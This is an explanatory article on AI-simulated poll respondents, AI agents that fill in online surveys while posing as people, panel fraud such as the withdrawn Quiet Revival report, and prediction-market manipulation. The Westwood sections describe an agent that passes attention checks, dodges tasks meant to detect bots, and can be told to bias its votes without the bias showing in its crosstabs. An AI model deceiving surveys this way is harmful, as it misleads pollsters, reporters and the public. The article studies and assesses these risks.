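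An election gives a fairer test because it doesn't rely on a survey as the standard. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares simulations with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. The simulations typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and the polls by 6.4, measured by root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. The polls were more accurate, but not by much, and 14 races is a small sample.

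Some evidence is favorable. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three open-weight models some of a person's answers to a 2024 election survey in Taiwan and had them predict that person's other answers. The models got 52% right, within 6 points of a statistical model trained on the same population. Accuracy was 67% on partisan attitudes but 23% on sovereignty, a central issue in Taiwanese politics. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that simulated corporate finance chiefs predicted how the real ones would answer a survey, both individually and on average. The predictions were weak for executives who hadn't taken the survey before, and would probably get worse if the real executives stopped answering. In both studies, the models had real answers from the people they were imitating.

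Aaru's own best example is New York City's mayoral primary, where its simulation came within 2,000 votes of the final count, according to Fortune (2026). One success that the company picked out afterwards is weak evidence of its usual accuracy, particularly given its miss in 2024.

Stronger models than the ones in these tests are now available and may do better, but in Verasight's first test, GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3 did worse than the small, older GPT-4o mini. Researchers writing for Harvard's Ash Center propose giving simulated people current news from the sources that people like them would read. When Morris and colleagues put current news into the prompts, most answers got worse because the model based each individual's answer on the national picture. They tested a cruder version of the idea, so a better one might still work.

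### A useful model or a fake poll

Few researchers object to every use of simulated respondents. Rothschild, Buskirk and colleagues (2025), in *Successfully Navigating the Disruption AI will Bring to Survey Research*, see high potential and manageable risk in having language models draft questions and look for confusing wording, since an expert can review the suggestions. They see limited benefit and high risk in using models as respondents. Campaigns also use simulations privately. Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, describes a British company building a tool to suggest topics to canvassers street by street. Bad suggestions would hurt the campaign but wouldn't mislead the public.

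The "magic" in Key's title comes from Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton, who was talking about combining simulated respondents with real ones. In one version, researchers simulate both a large population and the people in a small real survey. If the simulation overstates support by 6 points among the people who answered the survey, the researchers subtract 6 points from the large estimate. This can make a small survey more precise, provided the model predicts individuals reasonably well. Simply adding simulated people to a sample makes it look bigger but no more precise. In early 2026 the Public Sentiment Institute, the firm that later changed Florida voters' answers, did this when it "boosted" an online sample of 373 real people with 114 simulated ones.

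Aaru's *What we're doing here* makes the bolder claim that people predict their own behavior poorly and that simulations often do better than asking them. This could well be true of what people will buy or whether they will vote. But it is a weak defense of the maternal health figures, because in an opinion poll the person's answer is what the pollster wants to know.

Critics such as Nate Silver call results from simulated respondents fake polls. Silver, whom Key quotes, would rather spend a campaign's money on reaching a representative sample of real voters, and then perhaps use AI to help analyze data that competitors don't have. Pew Research Center experiments with simulations but never reports them as public opinion, because it believes polls exist to give real people a voice. Joseph Wright, who runs a simulation start-up, complained to Key that even the word "synthetic" is unfair because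 it suggests the results are fake.

Real polls also depend on models, since pollsters weight their data and guess who will vote, but those adjustments start from answers that people gave. If young men change their minds about a candidate next week, a poll can pick that up, while a simulation can't without new data. Morris and colleagues describe simulated results as predictions, not measurements, which seems right. By that standard, a prediction is a "fake poll" only if someone publishes it as a poll.

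### Whether a label is enough

Disclosing that respondents were simulated helps, though it may not settle the matter. Weatherby and Recht could trace the Axios figure to a simulation by following links because Heartland Forward had disclosed it. Median and Wedgewood published no such disclosure.

But labels can get lost when a figure is repeated. On March 31, twelve days after the interview with Walton, Axios ran a local story about the same campaign, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026). It attributes to the nonprofit the claim that "88% of Americans recognize maternal mortality as a serious issue" and mentions neither Aaru nor a simulation. The reporter probably didn't mean to mislead anyone. Journalists routinely leave out a poll's methods when they quote one number from it, and with a real poll that usually does little harm.

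Even when a news story keeps the simulation label, readers may not understand what it means. The corrected interview calls Aaru an AI simulation firm, but the same sentence still says its findings "show" what a majority of people trust. A reader who has never heard of simulated respondents could assume that Aaru used AI to analyze a survey.

A label also doesn't show whether the simulation is any good. Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say* cites research by the psychologist Jamie Cummins, who found that a few setup choices can dramatically change how well simulated answers match human ones. Outsiders can't judge those choices without seeing them, and Rothschild and colleagues report that several presenters at AAPOR's 2025 conference treated their prompts as trade secrets.

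The wording of the original release affects how easily a simulated poll is misreported. "88% of Americans say" is false if a reporter quotes it without the small print. "A computer model predicts that 88% of Americans would say" is harder to misquote, because a reporter would have to rewrite the sentence to remove the warning.

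## AI agents that answer real surveys

Heartland Forward knew that Aaru had simulated its respondents. A pollster can also publish a language model's answers unknowingly if someone uses an AI survey agent to fill in the questionnaire. The pollster may write fair questions, weight the answers properly and disclose its methods in full, and still be wrong about how many people took part. The error in the result depends on how many agents completed the survey and how much their answers differed from those of the people they replaced.

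Opt-in panels are the main target, and the usual motive is money. In a hypothetical example from Pew Research Center, someone makes $30,000 a month from five automated accounts. The accounts would earn that much if each completed 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece. On Pew's own panel, where each person has one account and gets fewer than two surveys a month, the same scheme would earn about $22. Someone could also use agents to push a poll toward a chosen result. So far the evidence for this comes from an experiment and some calculations, and there is no confirmed case of a rigged poll.

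### Westwood's experiment

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether a language model could pass for a survey-taker. His study, *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in 2025. His agent had two parts. One read the survey page and entered the answers, imitating how a person reads and types. The other, OpenAI's o4-mini model, chose the answers. For each run, Westwood invented a person by drawing age, sex, race, education, income, state and party at random, in roughly the proportions of the US population. The model kept a record of its earlier answers so that it wouldn't, for example, report two children on one page and none on the next. Its instructions ran to about 500 words and gave no guidance on particular questions.

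Westwood ran each main test 300 times, with a new invented person each time, and evaluated 43,800 answers to 139 questions in all. The headline figure is a 99.8% pass rate on 20 attention checks, questions that anyone reading carefully should get right. The agent failed 10 of 6,000 trials. It never claimed to have done anything impossible, such as visiting the moon. Some researchers try to catch language models with tasks that are easy for a model but hard for a person, such as reciting the Constitution. The agent declined 97.7% of those.

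The agent was less convincing in other ways. It named 75% of state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically good. Among the people it invented, 94% of those over 65 owned their homes and none of those under 30 did, although some real Americans under 30 own homes. Pew found the same exaggeration of differences between groups in simulated respondents. An analyst might notice this exaggeration in a file of 300 agents, but probably not if 30 agents were mixed in with 1,500 people.

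The 99.8% figure measures how often the model answers a check correctly, not how often an agent would get past everything else that a panel company looks at. To save time, Westwood had the model produce most of the answers directly, without operating a survey page. He showed the complete agent working on a real survey platform, but he didn't try to get it onto a commercial panel. His cost estimate of about five cents per survey, against a typical payment of $1.50, covers the use of the model but not the work of opening and keeping accounts.

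Westwood then added a sentence telling the agent to favor one party. In the original runs, 38% of the agents chose the Republican candidate for president in 2028. That share rose to 97% when the instruction favored Republicans and fell to 1% when it favored Democrats. The mix of party affiliations the agents reported barely changed, which makes the bias hard to see in the crosstabs. If 31 agents told to favor Republicans entered a poll, about nine of them would call themselves Democrats and choose the Republican. Added to 500 real Democrats, those nine would raise the share of Democrats choosing the Republican by less than 2 points.

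Agents may also distort a result that nobody is trying to rig. In a well-known political science experiment, researchers ask some people whether they would support a US strike on a democracy and ask others about a strike on a non-democracy. In a study of human respondents, 41% supported striking the democracy and 50% the non-democracy, a gap of 9 points. Among Westwood's agents, support was 23% and 57%, a gap of 34 points. Most of the agents could guess the purpose of the experiment. Westwood thinks they gave the answer the researchers seemed to want, though the models' general tendency to exaggerate could explain some of the gap.

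### How few answers reverse a lead

Suppose a poll has n real interviews, with the leading candidate at a and the trailing candidate at b, both written as fractions. The leader has a × n supporters and the other candidate has b × n. If m agents all choose the trailing candidate, that candidate moves ahead once b × n + m is larger than a × n, which means

m > (a − b)n

In a poll of 1,500 people with the candidates at 49% and 47%, the leader has 735 supporters and the other candidate has 705. The lead is 30 people, so 31 added agents who back the trailing candidate reverse it. If the pollster stops at 1,500 interviews, each agent takes a real person's place and 30 agents are enough.

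Westwood made this kind of calculation for seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents each, from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Changing which candidate led would have taken between 10 and 52 added answers. By the formula, those numbers correspond to leads of roughly half a point to 3 points.

These numbers of agents are small, and so is their effect. In the example, 31 agents produce a result of 736 to 735, which news reports would call a tie because both candidates round to 48%. It takes 62 agents to make the candidates swap their published 49% and 47%. Even that change is well within the range of chance. The margin of error on a lead in a poll of 1,500 is about 5 points, so careful readers would already have considered the original 2-point lead too close to call.

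Westwood also calculated that 55 to 97 added answers would change who leads and put the new result outside the margin of error. This calculation seems to use the margin for one candidate's share, which is about 2.5 points in a poll of this size. About 45 answers beyond a tie create a lead of 2.7 points, just over that margin. But the margin on a lead is about twice as large, so a lead that chance alone would rarely produce needs roughly 90 to 140 added answers, which is still under a tenth of the sample.

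A small push could matter more in polling averages. Averaging works because chance errors in different polls tend to cancel out, but agents working for the same side would push every poll they entered in the same direction. Westwood simulated ten polls in which someone had infiltrated five. Fewer than 30 biased answers in each affected sample of 1,500 were enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie. This fits the arithmetic, since 30 agents move one poll's lead by about 2 points and so move the average by about 1 point when half the polls are affected. None of the five polls would look like an outlier. The same push would have more effect on an issue that only one or two pollsters have asked about.

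### What the sum leaves out

The formula assumes that the agents are already in the sample. Westwood acknowledges that they first need accounts on the panel, and that the panel company has to invite those accounts to the right survey. If the company picks members at random, agents will on average make up the same share of the poll as they do of the panel. To get 31 agents into the example poll, they would need to hold about 2% of all active accounts, or 2,000 on a panel of 100,000. Getting agents into a poll is easier where survey-takers can choose their surveys or a marketplace routes them from one survey to the next. Westwood considers "river" samples, which take whoever clicks on a link online, the most exposed, and thinks samples drawn from home addresses are probably immune.

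Panel companies also try to keep false accounts out. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) lists what someone would need to run an agent on its panel: a phone number from a major US carrier, personal details that match public records, a consistent location, and answers that stay consistent over months of surveys. The company also limits how many surveys each member can take, so a successful fraudster would earn little. Verasight is advertising its own panel, and the list doesn't show how often the checks work. Still, a fraudster would have to spend time or money to meet each requirement for every account, and the five-cent estimate doesn't include that.

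Quotas only partly protect surveys from AI agents. Many pollsters set a target number of respondents for each group, such as by age and sex, and turn people away once a group is full. This limits how many agents can answer as members of any one group. But groups with few real volunteers take longest to fill, so the survey stays open longest to accounts that claim to belong to them.

Weighting can reduce or increase the effect of fake responses. With the weights from the earlier example, 0.67 for graduates and 1.5 for everyone else, reversing a 30-person lead takes 46 agents if they all pose as graduates but only 21 if they pose as non-graduates. Weighting by party would largely cancel the effect of agents who all claimed to be Republicans, but not that of Westwood's agents, which kept a normal mix of parties and changed only their votes.

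Pollsters also remove answers that look suspicious. If screening catches nine agents in ten, an attacker has to send 310 to get 31 through. Nobody outside the polling companies knows the share of agents caught, and it probably differs a lot between companies.

### How many agents there are

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that Westwood overstated the danger. Two of the five authors have ties to Prolific, a company that supplies survey-takers to researchers. Andrew Gordon works there and David Rothschild used to advise it, as the reply discloses. The authors sent the reply to PNAS in February 2026 and published it themselves after the journal rejected it in May.

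Rothschild and colleagues' main complaint is that Westwood treats three different risks as one. People may use a chatbot to help with their answers. An agent may complete a survey after a person gives it the link. Or an agent may be a panel member with no human involved, keeping up an identity for months while the company compares its device, behavior and answers with everyone else's. They say Westwood demonstrated the second risk, then drew conclusions about agents remaining undetected on panels, which he never tested.

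Westwood cites a 2024 finding that 34% of respondents in a Prolific sample had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Those people presumably still chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, so the figure is weak evidence of whether agents are distorting toplines. Rothschild and colleagues are right that the experiment left out the panel's defenses, but they expect an agent to do more than a manipulator would need. A person could open the accounts and leave only the answering to the model. The obstacle would then be opening enough accounts, which is the stronger part of their argument.

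The reply also says that nobody can check Westwood's claims because he withholds his code. According to the paper, the code for generating and analyzing the answers is public, and he withheld only the scripts that enter answers on a survey platform, to prevent misuse. The complaint is therefore too broad, though an outsider would need the missing scripts to test the agent against a real panel.

Prolific paid for a count of AI agents on real survey panels. The study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, starts from the point that showing what agents can do doesn't show that people are using them. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers collected about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, and a detection tool made by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% as probably not written by a human. The tool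 flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth supplier, Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

Even the flagged responses didn't look like the work of modern chatbots, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. When the researchers had three chatbots take the survey, the chatbots did better than the humans on nearly every measure of quality. Gordon, the lead author, concluded that the flagged responses probably came from the simple scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for decades.

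How reliable this finding is depends on the tool. In a trial, it caught all 125 surveys completed by AI (25 each from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Prolific's own agent) and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. That is a good result, but with only about 125 surveys of each kind, the true error rate could still be over 2%. A false-alarm rate of that size could account for every response flagged at the 12 suppliers, so the real number of agents there might be close to zero. The more serious uncertainty is about agents that the tool misses, since catching popular chatbots doesn't show that it would catch an agent designed to avoid it. The researchers also recruited people with high approval ratings, so the figures may not apply to newer or less reliable accounts.

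Westwood declined an invitation to work on the study. He told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and that outsiders can't verify the results, because the company hasn't let them use its tool. Both objections are fair, but neither is a reason to think the true number is high, and Westwood writes in his own paper that he doesn't believe agents dominate online panels. A separate study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested its detection methods on verified humans and three AI agents before using them on seven platforms, and reports high variance. If that means large differences between platforms, it would fit the contrast between Mechanical Turk and the rest.

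These counts will also go out of date. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. According to the Taiwan Empirical Survey Data Platform's *Conference Recap* (2026), Westwood said in a talk in Taiwan on July 31, 2026, that detection is an arms race and that the present methods will eventually fail. He suggested looking instead at physical signals from phones, such as the pressure of a finger on the screen.

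### What screening removes

Gordon and Westwood agree that people were corrupting online surveys long before language models could. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes one researcher's estimate that 5% to 10% of the data is junk, depending on the platform. Mercer's study for Pew, which used the trap question about visiting the International Space Station, also tested how well pollsters can remove bogus respondents.

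Mercer compared three methods for screening out bogus respondents, using the same people, who took the survey in November 2024. The first method dropped anyone who failed a trap question. The second used a commercial prescreening service, which asks a few questions before the survey starts and checks technical details such as the person's device and location. The third was voter-file matching, where the pollster asks for a name and address and keeps only people who appear in a national database of registered voters. Since nobody knows which respondents were bogus, Mercer looked for signs such as answering "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions, many of them about uncommon things, or picking whichever answer came first in the list.

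| Method | Share of sample removed | Said "yes" to 10 or more of 15 questions | Average advantage of being listed first | Reported 2024 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | None | 7% | 7 points | Tie |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points | Harris +3 |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 4 points | Harris +6 |
| Voter-file matching | 64% | 12% | 9 points | Harris +7 |

Voter-file matching made the data worse, even though it checks people against official records. About half the sample refused to give a name and address, and most of these people seem to have been honest respondents who valued their privacy. Only 3% of them said "yes" to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who gave their details. The method therefore removed the more reliable half of the sample and kept many bogus respondents in the other half, some of whom gave details that matched a real voter, though not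 necessarily themselves.

This is a warning about identity checks in general, including the public-records check that Verasight describes, but not a direct test of them. Mercer asked people from an online marketplace to volunteer their address for a single survey. A panel that requires identification when people join would lose privacy-minded people at the start, and could check the rest more carefully.

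Donald Trump won the election by about 2 points, so the unscreened sample, which showed a tie, was closer to the result than any of the cleaned samples. According to Mercer, the genuine respondents leaned too far toward Kamala Harris, the bogus ones disproportionately said they had voted for Trump, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. The bogus respondents seem to name whoever won, and probably weren't Republicans. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, respondents with the same habit of saying "yes" claimed by large margins to have voted for Biden.

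AI played little visible part in this. About 1% of the answers to an open-ended question looked recognizably like a chatbot's, and Mercer notes that subtler ones may have slipped through. The survey also predates Westwood's paper by almost a year. Its results therefore mostly reflect careless or dishonest people and simple bots, and may not apply to better agents. Trap questions worked well for removing people who say "yes" to everything, but Westwood's agent answered such questions correctly every time.

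### The Quiet Revival

In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report that used surveys by the polling company YouGov. It said the share of adults in England and Wales who were Christian and went to church at least monthly had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. Among people aged 18 to 24, the reported share rose from 4% to 16%, according to Premier Christian News. The press and churches gave the report a great deal of attention.

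The surveys were large, with 19,101 people in 2018 and 13,146 in 2024. Humanists UK's *Religious revival claims fatally undermined by contradictory data* quotes the Bible Society's claim that both had a 1% margin of error and were therefore "highly reliable". The standard margin-of-error formula does give about 1 point for samples of this size, even at the stricter 99% confidence level that the society used. But the formula assumes a random sample, and YouGov's respondents come from an opt-in panel. It also doesn't account for people who lie, and a bigger sample doesn't reduce the error they cause if the share of bogus respondents stays the same.

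Other surveys contradicted these findings. Humanists UK, which campaigned for a retraction, pointed to a survey of 30,000 people that YouGov itself had carried out a few months earlier for the British Election Study. That survey put monthly churchgoing at 6.6%. In January 2026 Pew Research Center also questioned the revival, citing the British Social Attitudes survey, which uses random samples. In that survey, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were Christian churchgoers fell from 8% in 2018 to 6% in 2024.

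The Bible Society withdrew the report on March 26, 2026. In the statement *Bible Society withdraws its “Quiet Revival” report*, chief executive Paul Williams (2026) wrote that the society had asked YouGov about the data repeatedly over 15 months and received assurances each time. Williams wrote that YouGov confirmed only in early March that it had "failed to activate key quality control technologies". He added that the error didn't make all the findings wrong, and that other evidence pointed to growing interest in Christianity among the young.

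YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* accepts full responsibility and says that the Bible Society reported the data accurately. It says that some anti-fraud measures "were not administered in the optimal way". When YouGov reanalyzed the data, it found an unusually high number of fraudulent respondents in the groups that the report had emphasized, "enough to make a few points difference to the key result". The whole reported rise was 4 points, so fraud could account for most of it. YouGov had rechecked the data when the report first attracted attention and had found nothing wrong. It found the problem later, using better tools that the Bible Society had no access to.

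The survey's quotas for combinations of age and ethnicity made things worse. YouGov had set them to represent young people from ethnic minorities well. But panels have few genuine members in these groups, and fraudsters tend to claim they belong to them because they expect more surveys and rewards. The quotas therefore drew in more false accounts, which may be why YouGov's survey for the British Election Study had such different results.

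A small share of fraudulent respondents can distort a survey's result. If the true figure was still 8% and every fraudulent respondent claimed to go to church monthly, about 570 of them in a sample of 13,146, or a little over 4%, would be enough to raise the result to 12%. If only half of them made that claim, they would need to make up about 9.5% of the sample. These figures are illustrative because YouGov's statement doesn't give the number of fraudulent respondents it found.

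Neither YouGov's statement nor Williams's mentions AI. Church Times' *Bible Society says its Quiet Revival report was based on a ‘faulty’ survey* (2026) quotes the society's account of the checks that weren't working properly, which were meant to exclude people outside the UK, people taking the survey more than once, and people giving careless or random answers. Someone taking surveys under several names for the rewards could do all of that by hand, without AI. Some of the accounts may have been automated, but this may never become clear because YouGov can't apply all of its newer checks to the 2024 data.

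The fraudsters presumably wanted the rewards, and nobody has suggested that they were trying to make Britain look more religious. That makes the 12% a borderline case of a manufactured number, like the finding about young Americans and the Holocaust. Journalists and churches still discussed the revival for almost a year, much as they might have if someone had faked the number on purpose.

The withdrawal doesn't settle whether churchgoing rose or fell, but better evidence suggests it fell. NatCen, which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, reported that monthly attendance had fallen in every age group between 2017 and autumn 2025. In his July talk, four months after the retraction, Westwood still named YouGov among the sources he trusts. YouGov agreed to repeat the survey with its checks in place. Psephizo's *What has happened to the Quiet Revival?*, an interview with Williams, says that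 the society was also looking for other companies to survey random samples and expected to publish its next report in about October 2026.

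## Pushed market prices and the news they make

Someone can distort a prediction market's price just by buying contracts, whereas distorting a poll requires inventing respondents or posing as them. The purchase and the resulting price are both real, so the price is manufactured only if the trader meant to distort it. Outsiders can rarely prove that intent, because a trader who wants to mislead people places the same orders as one who is confident in the prediction.

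### What it costs to move a price

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of everyone's standing offers to buy and sell. Suppose people are offering to sell 500 "Yes" contracts on a candidate at 63 cents, 400 at 64 cents, and more at 65 cents. A trader who buys the first 900 pays $571. A site that displays the price of the last trade as a percentage, as Kalshi's does, now shows 64%. If the trader buys one more contract, at 65 cents, the site shows 65%.

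Unlike an advertiser, the trader may get the $571 back. The 900 contracts pay $900 if the candidate wins, a profit of $329, and nothing if the candidate loses. If the true chance of winning is 63%, the contracts are worth $567 on average, so the trader's expected loss is only about $4 before fees.

Keeping the price up costs more than moving it. Anyone who thinks 63% is right will sell at 65 cents, so the trader must either keep buying or let the price fall back. The trader loses an average of 2 cents on each contract bought at 65 cents and 12 cents on each one bought at 75. Holding the price at 75 cents while others sell 10,000 contracts would tie up $7,500, of which the trader would lose $1,200 on average. The cost therefore depends mostly on how many people notice the wrong price and have money to bet against it.

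Two other tricks don't require the trader to take much of a position. Spoofing is placing orders one intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. A large bid just below the current price suggests somebody is eager to buy, and others may raise their own bids before it disappears. In wash trading, the same person is on both sides of a trade, often through two accounts. The money stays with that person, but the trade adds to the market's reported volume, which readers may take as a sign that the price is reliable. People also wash trade for reasons unrelated to the price. CoinDesk's *U.S. Election Betting* (2024) mentions an allegation that Polymarket users did so hoping to earn a digital token that the company might one day give away.

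Thin markets are exposed to all of this because there are few orders to buy through and few people watching. A market can be thin despite a high trading volume, which counts every trade since the market opened and doesn't show how many orders are waiting now. By early June 2026, traders had exchanged $51 million on Kalshi's contract for the Los Angeles mayoral election, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Markets See Bass-Pratt Runoff Taking Shape For Los Angeles Mayor*. Yet in the week before Karen Bass promoted the Median poll in August, the typical trade on that election was under $10, as Peoples and colleagues reported. A small poll has a wide margin of error that the pollster can publish, whereas a price in a thin market looks as precise as any other, as Vincent notes in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes*.

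In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) estimated how much trading usually goes with a five-point price move. They had no historical order books, so they measured how far each contract's price had tended to move per dollar of net buying. For the 43% of contracts where they could detect a clear relationship, the median amount traded for a five-point move was $21,773. The median ranged from $6,800 for contracts about culture to $110,183 for sports. The loss from such trading could be far smaller than the amount traded, as in the example above.

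### When the odds become the story

Prediction-market companies have made it easy for newsrooms to quote their prices. Polymarket has an exclusive arrangement with Dow Jones that covers The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch, and Kalshi has data partnerships with CNN, CNBC and Fox. Vincent writes that the companies are paying the media for this exposure, which he calls "paid sourcing" or "brand placement". Breen reports in *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* that CNN shows Kalshi's odds in its election segments. Campaigns quote the odds too. Eric Swalwell, then a candidate for governor of California, told a forum in March that his campaign was on top of "every poll, every predictive market".

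Ibrahim and Zaki studied how likely a price pushed by a trader is to reach the news. They compared 173.7 million Polymarket trades with 6,990 English-language articles from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned prediction markets. They used a language model to label sentences that quoted odds, and two people checked a sample of the labels. Ibrahim and Zaki then found 44,976 price jumps of at least five points that came with unusually heavy buying or selling on one side.

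In the three days after a price jump, articles on the market's subject were about a third more likely to quote its odds than in the same market's ordinary weeks. Journalists may have been reacting to the price, or an event such as a debate or an arrest may have both moved the price and drawn the press. The data can't separate the two explanations. The size of the jump mattered less than Ibrahim and Zaki had expected. The market's trading volume before the jump was nearly four times as strong a predictor of whether anyone cited the market.

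Obscure markets are less attractive to a manipulator than they look, because journalists rarely cite their price jumps. In the least traded fifth of markets, a five-point move came with about $5,200 of trading, but journalists cited only 0.55% of the jumps within a week. In the most traded fifth, the figures were about $57,000 and 6.9%. Dividing the trading amount by the citation rate gives roughly $940,000 for the least traded fifth and $820,000 for the most traded, and all five groups fall between $0.7 million and $1 million. Ibrahim and Zaki call this ratio epistemic leverage. They warn that nobody could actually buy coverage at that price, but they point out that a campaign or a government could easily afford a sum of that size.

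The ratio overstates a trader's cost, since the trader can sell the contracts again afterward. It also understates the cost of an additional news story, because journalists would have cited most of these markets anyway. If a jump raises the citation rate by a third, about three in four of the citations that follow would have appeared without it. But a manipulator may not need an additional story. It could be enough for a reporter who was already going to quote the odds to quote the wrong ones, as long as the price stays wrong until the reporter looks.

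Odds also reach people without going through journalists. CJR's *Polymarket Affiliates Are Spreading Misinformation on X* (2026) reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, found at least eleven accounts on X that presented themselves as news sources and had some stated link to Polymarket. Together they drew more than three times as many views as Polymarket's own account. In a post with more than five million views, one of them cited the National Association of Realtors for the claim that over 70% of licensed realtors hadn't sold a home in the previous year. According to the association's report, 5% of active realtors had no transactions. Nobody has shown that the account was trying to move a market, and the Tow Center notes that the false claims weren't necessarily connected to any bet. Some accounts presumably post whatever attracts attention.

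A correct price can also be used to spread a false story. Spencer Pratt's odds of reaching the runoff fell as officials counted votes in the Los Angeles primary in June. Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026) reports that the commentator David Freeman shared a Kalshi post with the odds and asked whether California was cheating, with the words "paid partnership" below in tiny type. Nithya Raman did overtake Pratt, so the fall in his odds had been reasonable given the count. Kalshi asked some of its paid influencers to delete posts of this kind, according to Semafor's *Kalshi asks paid influencers to delete posts on LA mayoral election*. Freeman has 1.7 million followers, and hundreds of thousands of people had seen one of his posts.

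### When a false number moves the odds

The Median poll is a small test of the reverse, whether an invented number can move a real price. Peoples and colleagues report that a contract on Bass winning rose on Kalshi from about 63 cents to about 65 cents within fifteen minutes. On Polymarket, roughly twenty accounts bought thousands of contracts in Bass's favor six minutes after a post about the poll. Markets did not move noticeably after Median's polls of Wisconsin and Nevada.

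Accounts differ on which post the market shifts followed, even within the Associated Press article. It first says the shifts came after Bass shared the numbers, then times the Kalshi rise from Median's own post and the Polymarket trades from "the tweet". Traders could be expected to react within minutes to a post from Bass, who was the mayor. But Median had hardly any followers, so a burst of trading right after its own post would suggest that somebody was watching for it, or had learned of it from one of the accounts that collect polls.

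Twenty accounts could belong to twenty people who read the same post, or to one person. If the purpose was profit, there was little to make. Someone who bought 5,000 contracts at 63 cents and managed to sell them all at 65 would have made $100 before fees. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* reports that Rahil Prakash, who created Median, has a Kalshi account, but that Kalshi found no bets from it on the three races. A Polymarket employee said he didn't appear to have an account there, which is weaker evidence because Polymarket's larger overseas platform lets people trade anonymously.

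Kalshi spokesman Jack Such called election markets "a filter for misinformation", since traders lose money when they act on bad information. He pointed out that news outlets and a campaign had believed the poll while the markets "barely reacted at all". The price did move toward the false result, but two cents is a modest response to a supposed 12-point lead, which gives his claim some support. A trader who had checked Median's background would also have had reason to sell. But traders might give little weight to any single poll three months before an election, real or invented, or they might not have been paying attention. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how far the same market moved after a genuine poll with a similar result.

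Kalshi also cited its own study of a market on the Los Angeles primary, in which a trader put more than a million dollars on Pratt and moved the odds for only nine seconds. That market was busy and the primary was attracting national attention, so the study is weak evidence about trading in August, when a typical trade was under $10.

*Manufactured Odds* (2026), a report by Alethea, a company that sells monitoring of online threats, argues that betting gives producers of cheap AI-made content a new reason to spread false stories. If people can bet on whether a company will go bankrupt, for example, these producers can see which rumor would be profitable. Alethea counted about 1,500 posts alleging that the food company Beyond Meat had filed for bankruptcy, which it hadn't, and found that the posts and the betting odds peaked together in late March 2026. Beyond Meat's quarterly earnings report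 came out around the same time and would likely affect both. Alethea states that it is not claiming a causal link. The idea is plausible because AI makes it easy to publish many versions of the same rumor, but so far it rests only on an argument about incentives.

The clearest recent case of manipulation involved Polymarket contracts on whether the price of bitcoin would go up or down over five minutes. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), traders who held these contracts bought or sold bitcoin just before the end to push its price in the direction they had bet on. For those few seconds, other people saw the distorted price too. The case involved no false report, and no one has shown that it involved AI. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports that the researchers examined about 16,000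 contracts over two months and estimated that the practice moved roughly $1.28 million from ordinary participants to more sophisticated ones. On July 30, 2026, Polymarket announced that it would settle the contracts on an average price over time, which a push in the last few seconds barely changes. The researchers found that manipulation fell sharply.

### How long a push lasts

Economists long believed that manipulation would correct itself. In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter had people trade an asset whose value each knew only in part, and promised some of them a bonus if the price ended up high. Those traders bid more, but the others expected this and became more willing to sell, and prices were as accurate as in the sessions without bonuses. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) uses a mathematical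 model to show that attempted manipulation can even make the price more accurate on average. A manipulator who trades at bad prices loses money to better-informed traders, which makes it more profitable to be well informed, so more people gather information. Kalshi's "filter" argument is a version of the same idea.

The result depends on the other traders having enough money to push back and knowing that somebody may be pushing the price, but not how far. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that determined and well-funded manipulators in laboratory markets could mislead people who relied on the price. Porter worked on both experiments, so the disagreement probably reflects the different conditions more than the researchers' views. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that participants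 who had to base decisions on a market price made worse ones when they merely suspected manipulation, because they ignored useful information.

Laboratory traders are mostly students dealing with abstract questions, so evidence from real election markets is more useful. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied three such markets. The oldest data come from New York, where people bet openly on elections between 1880 and 1944 and newspapers printed the odds almost daily each October. In 1916 the betting reached $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. The parties regularly accused each other of placing or faking bets to make their own candidates look stronger. After these alleged attacks, the odds returned to near their earlier level within days.

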